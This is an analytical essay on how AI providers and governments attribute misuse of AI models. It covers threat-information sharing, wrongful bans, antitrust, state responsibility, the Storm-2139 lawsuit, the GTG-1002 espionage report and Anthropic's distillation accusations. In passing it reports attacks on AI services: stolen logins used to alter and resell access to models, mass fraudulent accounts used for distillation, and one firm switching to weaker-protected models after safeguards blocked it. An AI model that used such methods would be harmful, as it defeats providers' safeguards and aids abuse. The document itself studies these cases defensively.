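Banking, healthcare and other industries have information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). Members send indicators and warnings about attacks to the centre, which passes them on, often without naming the member that was attacked. Government cybersecurity agencies run similar exchanges with companies. In July 2025 the US government's AI Action Plan called for an ISAC for AI security threats.

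Such centres could connect a provider's evidence with a victim's. For example, a bank might recognise a phishing domain that an AI provider found in a user's prompts. But members share most alerts in confidence, so outsiders rarely learn whether an alert led anyone to treat two named actors as one. A centre also can't match records that its members won't submit.

Exchanges between two companies have produced more public results than these formal bodies have. Besides the Instagram account, OpenAI reports that it and Meta each shared information on scammers that led to further investigations and bans. Two companies can agree quickly on what one case requires and keep the details between them. But this favours companies whose investigators already know each other. A small provider without such contacts may never hear about an actor that has moved to its service.

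### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and AI companies signed a declaration in Paris, promising to work on "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and notes that the list is still open. Google, Meta, the United States and China appear on neither list.

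The signatories call rapid alert systems "essential" but don't set one up. They recognise the value of sharing timely information about serious cyber incidents, incidents in which people lose control of an AI, and early signs of serious harm. They will explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". The text doesn't mention actor names or how to compare evidence. A small influence operation like A2Z would probably not be serious enough for an alert.

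Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. So far it is only a promise, but it could help companies match actors if the signatories agreed on a common format for alerts that included each company's name for the actor and its evidence for any link.

### Does wide sharing stop anyone?

Actors often use several companies' models, and OpenAI's Ben Nimmo told reporters that each company's investigators then get "just a glimpse". Companies that share their findings can combine these partial views and warn other providers when someone loses access to one service.

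A2Z offers some evidence that sharing information helps. After OpenAI banned the operation and shared information with other companies, the social media accounts it had identified went quiet for many weeks. But OpenAI notes that the operation relied on AI for almost every step, so the ban alone might have stopped it. Some accounts returned in August, which suggests that the operators eventually found a replacement for OpenAI's models.

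### Wrongful bans that spread

Providers sometimes ban the wrong person. Many suspicious requests, such as translating a text or building a website, fall into what OpenAI calls a "gray zone" because they could be part of a crime or entirely innocent. A company that receives only the address and the word "banned" can't look at the rest of the account's activity, as the company that made the decision can.

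Suppose a provider shares 10,000 bans, of which 1% are mistakes, and four other providers automatically copy them. If the 100 innocent users have accounts with all five providers, they receive 500 wrongful bans instead of 100. A sixth provider might then see five bans for each person and think that five investigators had reached the same conclusion. Someone who needs these tools for work could lose access to all of them without knowing where the mistake began.

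Stolen keys and resellers make such mistakes more likely, because an address that a provider shares as the attacker's may belong to a victim like Rosa or to a reseller.

The most important safeguard is for a company that receives a shared ban to treat it as a reason to investigate, and to ban a user only if it finds evidence in its own records. The sender should state what it observed, how confident it is and which company made the original observation. Each entry should expire unless someone renews it. If the sender reverses a ban, it should tell every recipient. Users should be able to find out that another company's report contributed to their ban. These rules would let some attackers continue for longer, so companies might allow a short suspension in urgent cases, followed by a human review.

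### Surveillance of users

People ask AI models about their health, their work and their politics. If providers pooled prompts, the combined records could reveal far more about a person than any one company's records do, and a government might demand access to them. "Threat actor" is also a flexible term that one government might apply to a ransomware gang and another to a dissident.

Providers can reduce this risk by sharing information only about accounts they have already banned or are investigating, and by leaving out prompts unless the case depends on them. They can also set a date for deleting unmatched records and keep a log that an independent auditor can inspect. Private set intersection protects the names of users who don't match, but providers still need rules for who belongs on the lists. Ideally, the rules would also require governments to get a court order for customer data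 instead of using the exchange to avoid one.

### Competition law

AI providers are competitors, and their customer lists are commercially valuable. If they agreed to refuse someone service, a court might treat the agreement as an illegal boycott. According to Lawfare, closer cooperation between AI companies faces legal uncertainty because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on such agreements, prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, reports that US agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. The agencies have since opened an inquiry into possible new guidance.

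Two proposals in Congress would give companies more protection. Latta's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* proposed that sharing information in good faith, exclusively for an AI security purpose, would not violate antitrust law. A narrower Senate bill, introduced on 23 July (AIP, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026*, 2026), would create an affirmative defence (Office of Senator Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, 2026). A company could still face a lawsuit, but it could defend itself by showing that it had collaborated in good faith only to address a covered risk. The senator's office argues that current law protects the sharing of cyber threats but not of AI threats. Schnabel and Crane's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) also argues that legislation would keep antitrust law from deterring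 legitimate cooperation.

The uncertainty may discourage broad sharing, but it hasn't stopped narrow exchanges. OpenAI and Meta were sharing information by 2024, and the Forum designed its agreement to comply with antitrust law. Companies can lower the antitrust risk when matching actors by exchanging only the evidence for a case, leaving out prices and business plans, and deciding separately whom to ban. A neutral operator could run private set intersection so that neither company's sales staff see how many customers the two have in common.

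A broader exemption would be harder to justify. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes AI companies' requests for protection that would let them coordinate a slowdown in development, but they don't need that protection to compare two lists of suspicious accounts.

### Tipping off the actor

The more people who receive an indicator, the more likely it is to reach the actor, who can then replace the server or abandon the account it identifies. A recipient can also reveal an investigation by banning an account too soon. The danger is greater when governments take part, since one of them may sponsor the actor or employ its customers.

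Companies can first share information with the few organisations likely to have relevant records, and widen the group later. Many security teams already label information with the Traffic Light Protocol, which sets how far recipients may share it. "Red" restricts it to the individuals who received it, while "clear" allows publication. Companies can also agree to ban linked accounts at the same time. But waiting may lead to more victims, so they should warn the people under attack immediately, even if they hold back the evidence about the actor for longer.

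### Publishing the result of a comparison

After a private comparison, the companies could tell readers what they compared. A hypothetical disclosure might read: "We compared 40 email addresses and 12 domains from each cluster. No addresses matched. Seven domains matched, of which five were under the attackers' sole control." This would show readers that the clusters shared infrastructure and that the link rests on more than one domain, without revealing any customer's identity. Readers still couldn't tell whether two teams were using the same servers.

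OpenAI could have published even more about A2Z, because the operation's posts on X and Facebook were public. It could have said how many of the roughly 150 accounts also appeared in the operation that Anthropic exposed, and whether the match relied on OpenAI's own customer records.

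## What governments do with an attribution, and what an error costs

Suing an account's owner, freezing their money or accusing their government takes a court or a state, which a ban does not. Each of the three actions requires identifying someone different.

### What each action requires

| Action | Who takes it | Whom they must identify | Usual test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account ban | AI provider | An account | A breach of the provider's terms |
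| Civil suit | Company or victim | A defendant, who may be unnamed at first | More likely than not, if the defendant contests it |
| Indictment | Prosecutors | Usually a named person | In the US, probable cause to charge and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict |
| Financial sanctions | Government | A person, company or agency | In the US, reason to believe that the target meets the legal criteria |
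| Export restrictions | Government | A company or other organisation | In the US, reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts |
| Diplomatic protest | Government | A state | No legal test |
| Countermeasures | Injured state | A state that is legally responsible | No agreed test, and the injured state bears the risk of error |

Only the civil standard of proof corresponds to a percentage, since "more likely than not" means above 50%. An actor name such as GTG-1002 is enough for a ban or a warning to defenders, but a bank needs a legal name or a cryptocurrency wallet to freeze an account.

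The main American tool for export restrictions is the Entity List. Exporters need a licence to supply controlled goods to the organisations on it. The Commerce Department can list a company because of a significant risk of future conduct, so it doesn't have to prove that the company has already done anything wrong.

Companies can win some court orders without identifying anyone. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *Order* (2021) granted Microsoft a default judgment and a permanent injunction against two "John Does", the unidentified operators of Thallium, which Microsoft considers a North Korean state group. Microsoft mainly wanted to take over the group's domains, and an order to transfer a domain works regardless of who registered it.

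### When a group's act counts as a state's

Misuse reports describe actors as "state-sponsored", "state-linked" or "aligned" with a government, but none of these is a legal category. The UN's International Law Commission set out the main rules in 2001. A group's act is also the state's act in any of these situations:

- The group is part of the government, as Russia's SVR is. The state is then responsible even if officers exceed their orders.
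- The law gives the group governmental powers, and it was using them.
- The group acted on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control.
- The state later adopted the act as its own.

Most disputes are about control. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and armed the contra rebels in Nicaragua. But it did not treat the rebels' abuses as American acts, because nobody had shown that the US had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of control in 1999, but the International Court declined to adopt it for state responsibility in 2007.

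Under the stricter test, a contractor acts for the state if a ministry tells it to break into a particular network, but a hacker who steals the same files and then looks for a buyer usually does not. Anthropic had low confidence in its judgement that GTG-14010 was a contractor rather than a Chinese security agency. The difference matters little to a defender, but in law, state control has to be proved only if the group was a contractor.

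The state must also have broken an obligation, and many governments don't regard espionage as a breach by itself. After a breach, the injured state may take countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, meant to make the other state stop. They must be proportionate and can't involve force. A government that takes them against the wrong state has broken the law, even if it made an honest mistake.

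Governments disagree about how much evidence they owe the public. A UN group of government experts agreed in 2015 that states should substantiate accusations of wrongful acts. Britain's attorney general argued in 2018 that no law requires a state to publish the evidence.

### Storm-2139: from handles to named people

In December 2024 Microsoft filed a lawsuit in Virginia against ten unnamed people over a network it calls Storm-2139. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members had used exposed customer logins to get into AI services, altered what the services could do and resold access. Some buyers used that access to make sexual images of celebrities.

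The court let Microsoft seize a website that was important to the operation. When the filings became public in January, people on the group's channels tried to guess who the "John Does" were. One post claimed that a member known as Fiz had leaked his first name on two code-hosting sites, and another linked to a LinkedIn profile. Suspected members emailed Microsoft's lawyers to blame each other, and some people posted the lawyers' personal details.

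The lawsuit therefore produced new evidence about identity, though accusations from people trying to shift blame need careful checking. In February 2025, Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025) gave full names for Fiz and three others, known as Drago, cg-dot and Asakuri. Microsoft wrote that they "appear" to live in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified a person in Illinois but dropped them from the suit to avoid complicating a possible criminal case, while keeping the right to sue them later.

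The name Storm-2139 covers people who wrote the tools, people who supplied access and people who only used it. Three of the remaining unnamed defendants had gained unlawful access but did not appear to have made prohibited images. Microsoft nevertheless alleged that every defendant acted as an agent of the others. If a court accepted that, someone wrongly placed in the group could be liable for what the other defendants did.

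Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* lists the case under yet another name, FizzDogg. It reports the seizure of domains but no arrests, although Microsoft had said in 2025 that it was preparing criminal referrals. The same list shows that a civil case can be followed by convictions. Microsoft seized 240 domains from a phishing service called Fake ONNX in 2024, and in February 2026 an Egyptian court sentenced members of the group to two to three years in prison.

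Naming people also gives them a chance to answer. SDNY Blog's *Judge Cote Grants Google Permanent Injunction Against Botnet Operators* describes a case in which two named men argued that Google had never served them and that the court lacked jurisdiction, after which an early default against them was cancelled. They later lost because they failed to cooperate in producing evidence, so the court never fully tested Google's attribution.

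### GTG-1002 in Washington and Beijing

Anthropic published its report on GTG-1002 on 13 November 2025. Thirteen days later, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to testify about it. In its letter, the committee described the attackers as "a PRC state-sponsored group" and called the case consequential for homeland security.

Eleven of the letter's twelve footnotes cite Anthropic's report, and the other cites a Wall Street Journal article on the same disclosure. The committee attributed the findings to Anthropic, but it mentioned no confirmation from a US agency and did not ask how Anthropic identified the group. That may be enough for a hearing, since members can question the witness. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, testified in December in Amodei's place.

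China's foreign ministry had already rejected the accusation for lack of evidence. According to The Star, its spokesperson added that China opposed hacking. No charges or sanctions against the group appear to have followed. Anthropic had not publicly named a person, company or agency that a government could charge or sanction.

### Copying Claude

Anthropic did name companies when it attributed model copying. It bars others from distilling Claude (training competing models on its answers) without permission. In February 2026, its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic described further campaigns by seven companies.

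| Company | Exchanges reported in February 2026 | Exchanges reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million in 14 days of July |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million between May and July |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No total |
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million between May and July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million in 17 days of June and July |
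| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 in 20 days of March and April |
| SenseTime | Not named | No total |

Anthropic stated high confidence both times. In February it said it had relied on IP addresses, request metadata, infrastructure and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and coordinated the timing of their requests, and Anthropic traced them to specific researchers. Details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. MiniMax's activity fitted its product plans, and when Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

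This is much more specific than what Anthropic published about GTG-1002, but outsiders still can't see the records. The attributions also combine several claims. Account data can show who sent the requests, but it is weaker evidence of what happened to the answers. Moonshot and DeepSeek were also passing some answers directly to their own customers. Anthropic says Alibaba used the transcripts to train three versions of its Qwen model. Anthropic could have learned this from the requests, because Alibaba was using Claude to help build its training systems.

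The September evidence against MiniMax is weaker. Anthropic says MiniMax ran a resale service through a shell company, and infers from the service's offering American models but no Chinese ones that its purpose was to collect training data. But any reseller to customers in China might make the same choice, since those customers can already buy Chinese models directly. SenseTime's case is different again, because it bought some of its transcripts from data vendors.

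Moonshot denied the charge and credited the gains in its Kimi K3 model to its own work on the architecture, according to The Next Web's *China accuses the US of ‘AI hegemonism’ and threatens countermeasures*. The article also reports that nobody has independently audited Anthropic's count of Moonshot's traffic. Some experts also questioned the framing. Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that distillation "is not inherently nefarious", since AI companies use it on their own models and academics use it in research.

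### How Washington used the accusation

American officials took up the accusation within weeks. OpenAI had made a similar one in a February memo to a House committee, and Mahmood cited that memo in testimony urging the government to act. New Kerala's *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reports that in April the White House promised to share intelligence with American companies and develop best practices. The State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, and TechRadar says the cable mentioned DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. An article in Just Security proposed going further in stages, using existing legal powers.

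In July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, accused Moonshot of copying Claude to build Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that companies caught doing this could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List. China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a common technique, that Washington had given no factual or legal grounds for punishment, and that China would take "all necessary measures" if harmed.

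In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also listed the American models each company had targeted. Anthropic named the other five companies but not StepFun, so the agencies must have had some other evidence. Readers can't tell how much of the agencies' case against the other five came from Anthropic.

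Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government aware[ness]". That awareness alone wouldn't make the copying an act of the Chinese state, because knowing about a company's conduct is different from directing or controlling it. China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that neither the ministry nor, as far as is publicly known, the companies answered the specific claims.

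*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US had put no company on the Entity List over distillation. In November the US listed Apex, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, because officials saw a significant risk that the listed companies would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips and will fight the listing, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026). Because the listing concerns chips, it doesn't prove the separate accusation that Alibaba copied Claude.

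The US also restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres that month. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) attributes delays to Chinese models to these rules and stronger blocks by OpenAI and Anthropic. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Anthropic had argued in February that limiting chips would also limit distillation. Anthropic's findings may have strengthened support for the rules, but the US can restrict access to data centres without proof that any one company copied a model.

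### Insurance

Whether an insurer pays can also depend on an attribution. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion after the NotPetya malware spread through its network in 2017. The American and British governments blamed Russia's military, and Merck's insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for "hostile or warlike action". In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled against the insurers because the exclusion required military action.

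In August 2022, Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, told its members to write clearer rules on state-backed cyberattacks. The requirement applied to standalone cyber policies that began or renewed from 31 March 2023. These policies must exclude, at a minimum, state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function or its security capabilities. They must also set out a "robust basis" for deciding whether a state was behind an attack.

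Model clauses that a London insurers' association published in 2021 set out how an insurer can attribute a cyberattack to a state. The main factor is whether the government of the country where the damaged computers are blames another state. Until it does, the insurer may rely on a reasonable inference. If the government takes too long or never decides, the insurer must prove the attribution with other evidence. The association later published versions that omit these provisions and leave more for a court to decide.

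Under such a clause, an AI provider's report could become evidence in a dispute over millions of dollars, and the difference between "state-sponsored" and "suspected state-sponsored" could affect the outcome. The insurer also gains if the attack is attributed to a state. But the exclusion that Lloyd's requires wouldn't apply to most attacks in this field, because stealing one company's data does not seriously impair a country.

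### Who should attribute in public

Governments have the strongest claim to accuse other states, because they can combine intercepted communications with companies' evidence and they answer for the diplomatic consequences. But those consequences also influence what they announce. Collins (2026), in *The US almost blacklisted DeepSeek for contributing to China's military and intelligence*, reports that the White House held back from listing DeepSeek to avoid raising tensions before a meeting between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. The absence of a listing therefore did not necessarily mean that the evidence was weak.

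Companies often have better records of what happened than governments do, and can publish sooner. The public would probably not have heard of GTG-1002 if Anthropic had not reported it. But Anthropic also has an interest in restraining competitors and promoting policies. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, responded to the GTG-1002 report by accusing its promoters of seeking "regulatory capture", according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. He meant that they wanted to frighten governments into regulating open-source models out of existence.

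A motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false, and LeCun's employer also competed with Anthropic. But the objection is stronger in the copying cases, because Anthropic accused its own rivals, relied on its own count of the evidence, and used the result to argue for export controls that would hold those rivals back.

*Stateless Attribution* (2017), a Microsoft-funded study by the American research organisation RAND, proposed that an independent global consortium investigate major attacks and publish its findings. The consortium would consist of technical experts and academics, with no formal state representatives. Governments or courts would then decide how to respond. Supporters hoped that countries would find such a body more credible than a rival's intelligence agency.

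The consortium's main difficulty is access to evidence, since it might see less than companies or governments do. It also couldn't compel anyone to cooperate, and an accused state could dismiss its findings. Researchers at Georgia Tech later tried to organise a network of universities for the same purpose. In 2020, the lawyers Yuval Shany and Michael Schmitt examined the idea of an international attribution mechanism and thought that states with strong intelligence services had little reason to want one. The CyberPeace Institute, founded in Geneva in 2019, has concentrated on recording attacks and the harm they do.

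An independent auditor could do a narrower job for AI misuse. A few companies hold most of the evidence in the copying cases, so the auditor could inspect a sample of Anthropic's records without spies or intercepted calls. It could check how Anthropic separated one company's requests from others on the same resale network, then publish a range for the total. This would answer the objection that Anthropic counted the traffic itself, but it wouldn't establish whether the Chinese government was involved.

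The legal scholar Kristen Eichensehr has proposed that governments making an accusation should publish enough evidence for others to check it against their own. This rule would also suit companies. It would help more than moving attribution to a new institution that has to accept the same private evidence on trust.

### Whether naming deters

The best-known evidence that naming hackers publicly works comes from Chinese hacking in the 2010s. Mandiant exposed the army unit behind APT1 in February 2013, and the US indicted five of its members in May 2014. In September 2015 China agreed not to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. FireEye's *Red Line Drawn* (2016) found that active break-ins by 72 suspected Chinese groups fell from more than 60 in early 2013 to fewer than ten in May 2016.

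The decline began about a year before the agreement, and FireEye thought that reforms in China's military had also contributed. Some groups may simply have become harder to detect, because attackers can learn from a public report which tools to replace. A study based on detected break-ins can't fully distinguish a drop in hacking from a drop in detection.

In 2020, Garrett Hinck and Tim Maurer reviewed American charges against state-linked hackers and doubted that indictments alone could change a state's behaviour. They saw more value in combining indictments with sanctions and diplomacy. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, also doubted that the White House's April plan would frighten Chinese AI companies.

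Anthropic's own figures suggest that he was right. The company named DeepSeek and Moonshot in February, and in its September report it attributed far more traffic to both. Better detection may explain part of the increase, and the two reports cover different periods, but the companies clearly hadn't stopped. Zhipu did change its behaviour when an attack became harder. After safeguards spoiled its results, it gave up trying to copy the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Fable model and switched to an older Claude model and another company's model with weaker protection.

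Seizing infrastructure has a measurable short-term effect. In December 2023 Microsoft took down websites belonging to Storm-1152, a group that sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Microsoft saw sign-up traffic fall by about 60% immediately afterwards, but the group tried to rebuild, and Microsoft returned to court in July 2024. This case is evidence for interrupting an operation, but it is little help in judging the effect of naming the people who run it.

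### A wrong answer and a late one

In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into American military computers. Some of the connections ran through the United Arab Emirates, and officials suspected that Iraq was trying to disrupt the deployment. Investigators then traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and another in Israel, whose aims had nothing to do with the war.

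The mistake did little damage because investigators corrected it within weeks, before the US had retaliated. It could have been very damaging if commanders had treated the coincidence in timing as proof. AI makes this kind of error easier to make, because a skilled attack is no longer good evidence that a state was behind it.

Delaying an attribution can also do harm. In June 2016 CrowdStrike publicly blamed two Russian groups for breaking into the Democratic National Committee. WikiLeaks published the stolen emails in July, but the US government did not formally accuse Russia until 7 October, a month before the presidential election. In 2020 the Senate Intelligence Committee listed the delay in definitive attribution among the factors that had limited the government's response. Officials had also feared that a public warning would look partisan or undermine confidence in the vote, so stronger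 technical evidence might not have led them to act much sooner.

### How sure to be before acting

The right threshold for acting depends on how much harm a mistaken action would do compared with the harm of waiting. The same is true when an analyst links two reports. The figures below are suggestions, not legal standards, and each applies only to the claim beside it.

| Action | Claim that needs support | Suggested minimum probability | If the claim is wrong |
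|---|---|---|---|
| Short account suspension | The account took part in the abuse | 50% | A person reviews it and restores access within days |
| Permanent ban | The account's owner took part knowingly | 80% | The owner can appeal, but may lose work |
| Public accusation against a person or company | That person or company was responsible | 95% | A correction reaches fewer people than the accusation |
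| Sanctions or an export restriction | The same, plus the conduct that the law covers | 95%, with evidence from more than one independent source | Removal can take years, and customers may not return |
| Countermeasures | The state directed or controlled an unlawful act | 99% | The state that acted has broken the law |

American law allows some of these steps on weaker evidence. For instance, the Commerce Department can restrict exports to a company because of a risk. A government may reasonably do this when the possible harm is very large, but it should describe the measure as a precaution so that others don't cite it as a finding of guilt.

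In the hotel Wi-Fi case, the illustrative 68% chance that the SVR was behind the Claude accounts would be too low to justify sanctions over them, and a public accusation should wait for better evidence. But Anthropic could ban the accounts without knowing who their users worked for, because it had seen the accounts being used to attack people.

The most urgent steps usually need the least attribution. SolarWinds customers could start searching their networks while FireEye knew the attackers only as UNC2452. The US imposed sanctions on Russia four months later, when it formally blamed the SVR.
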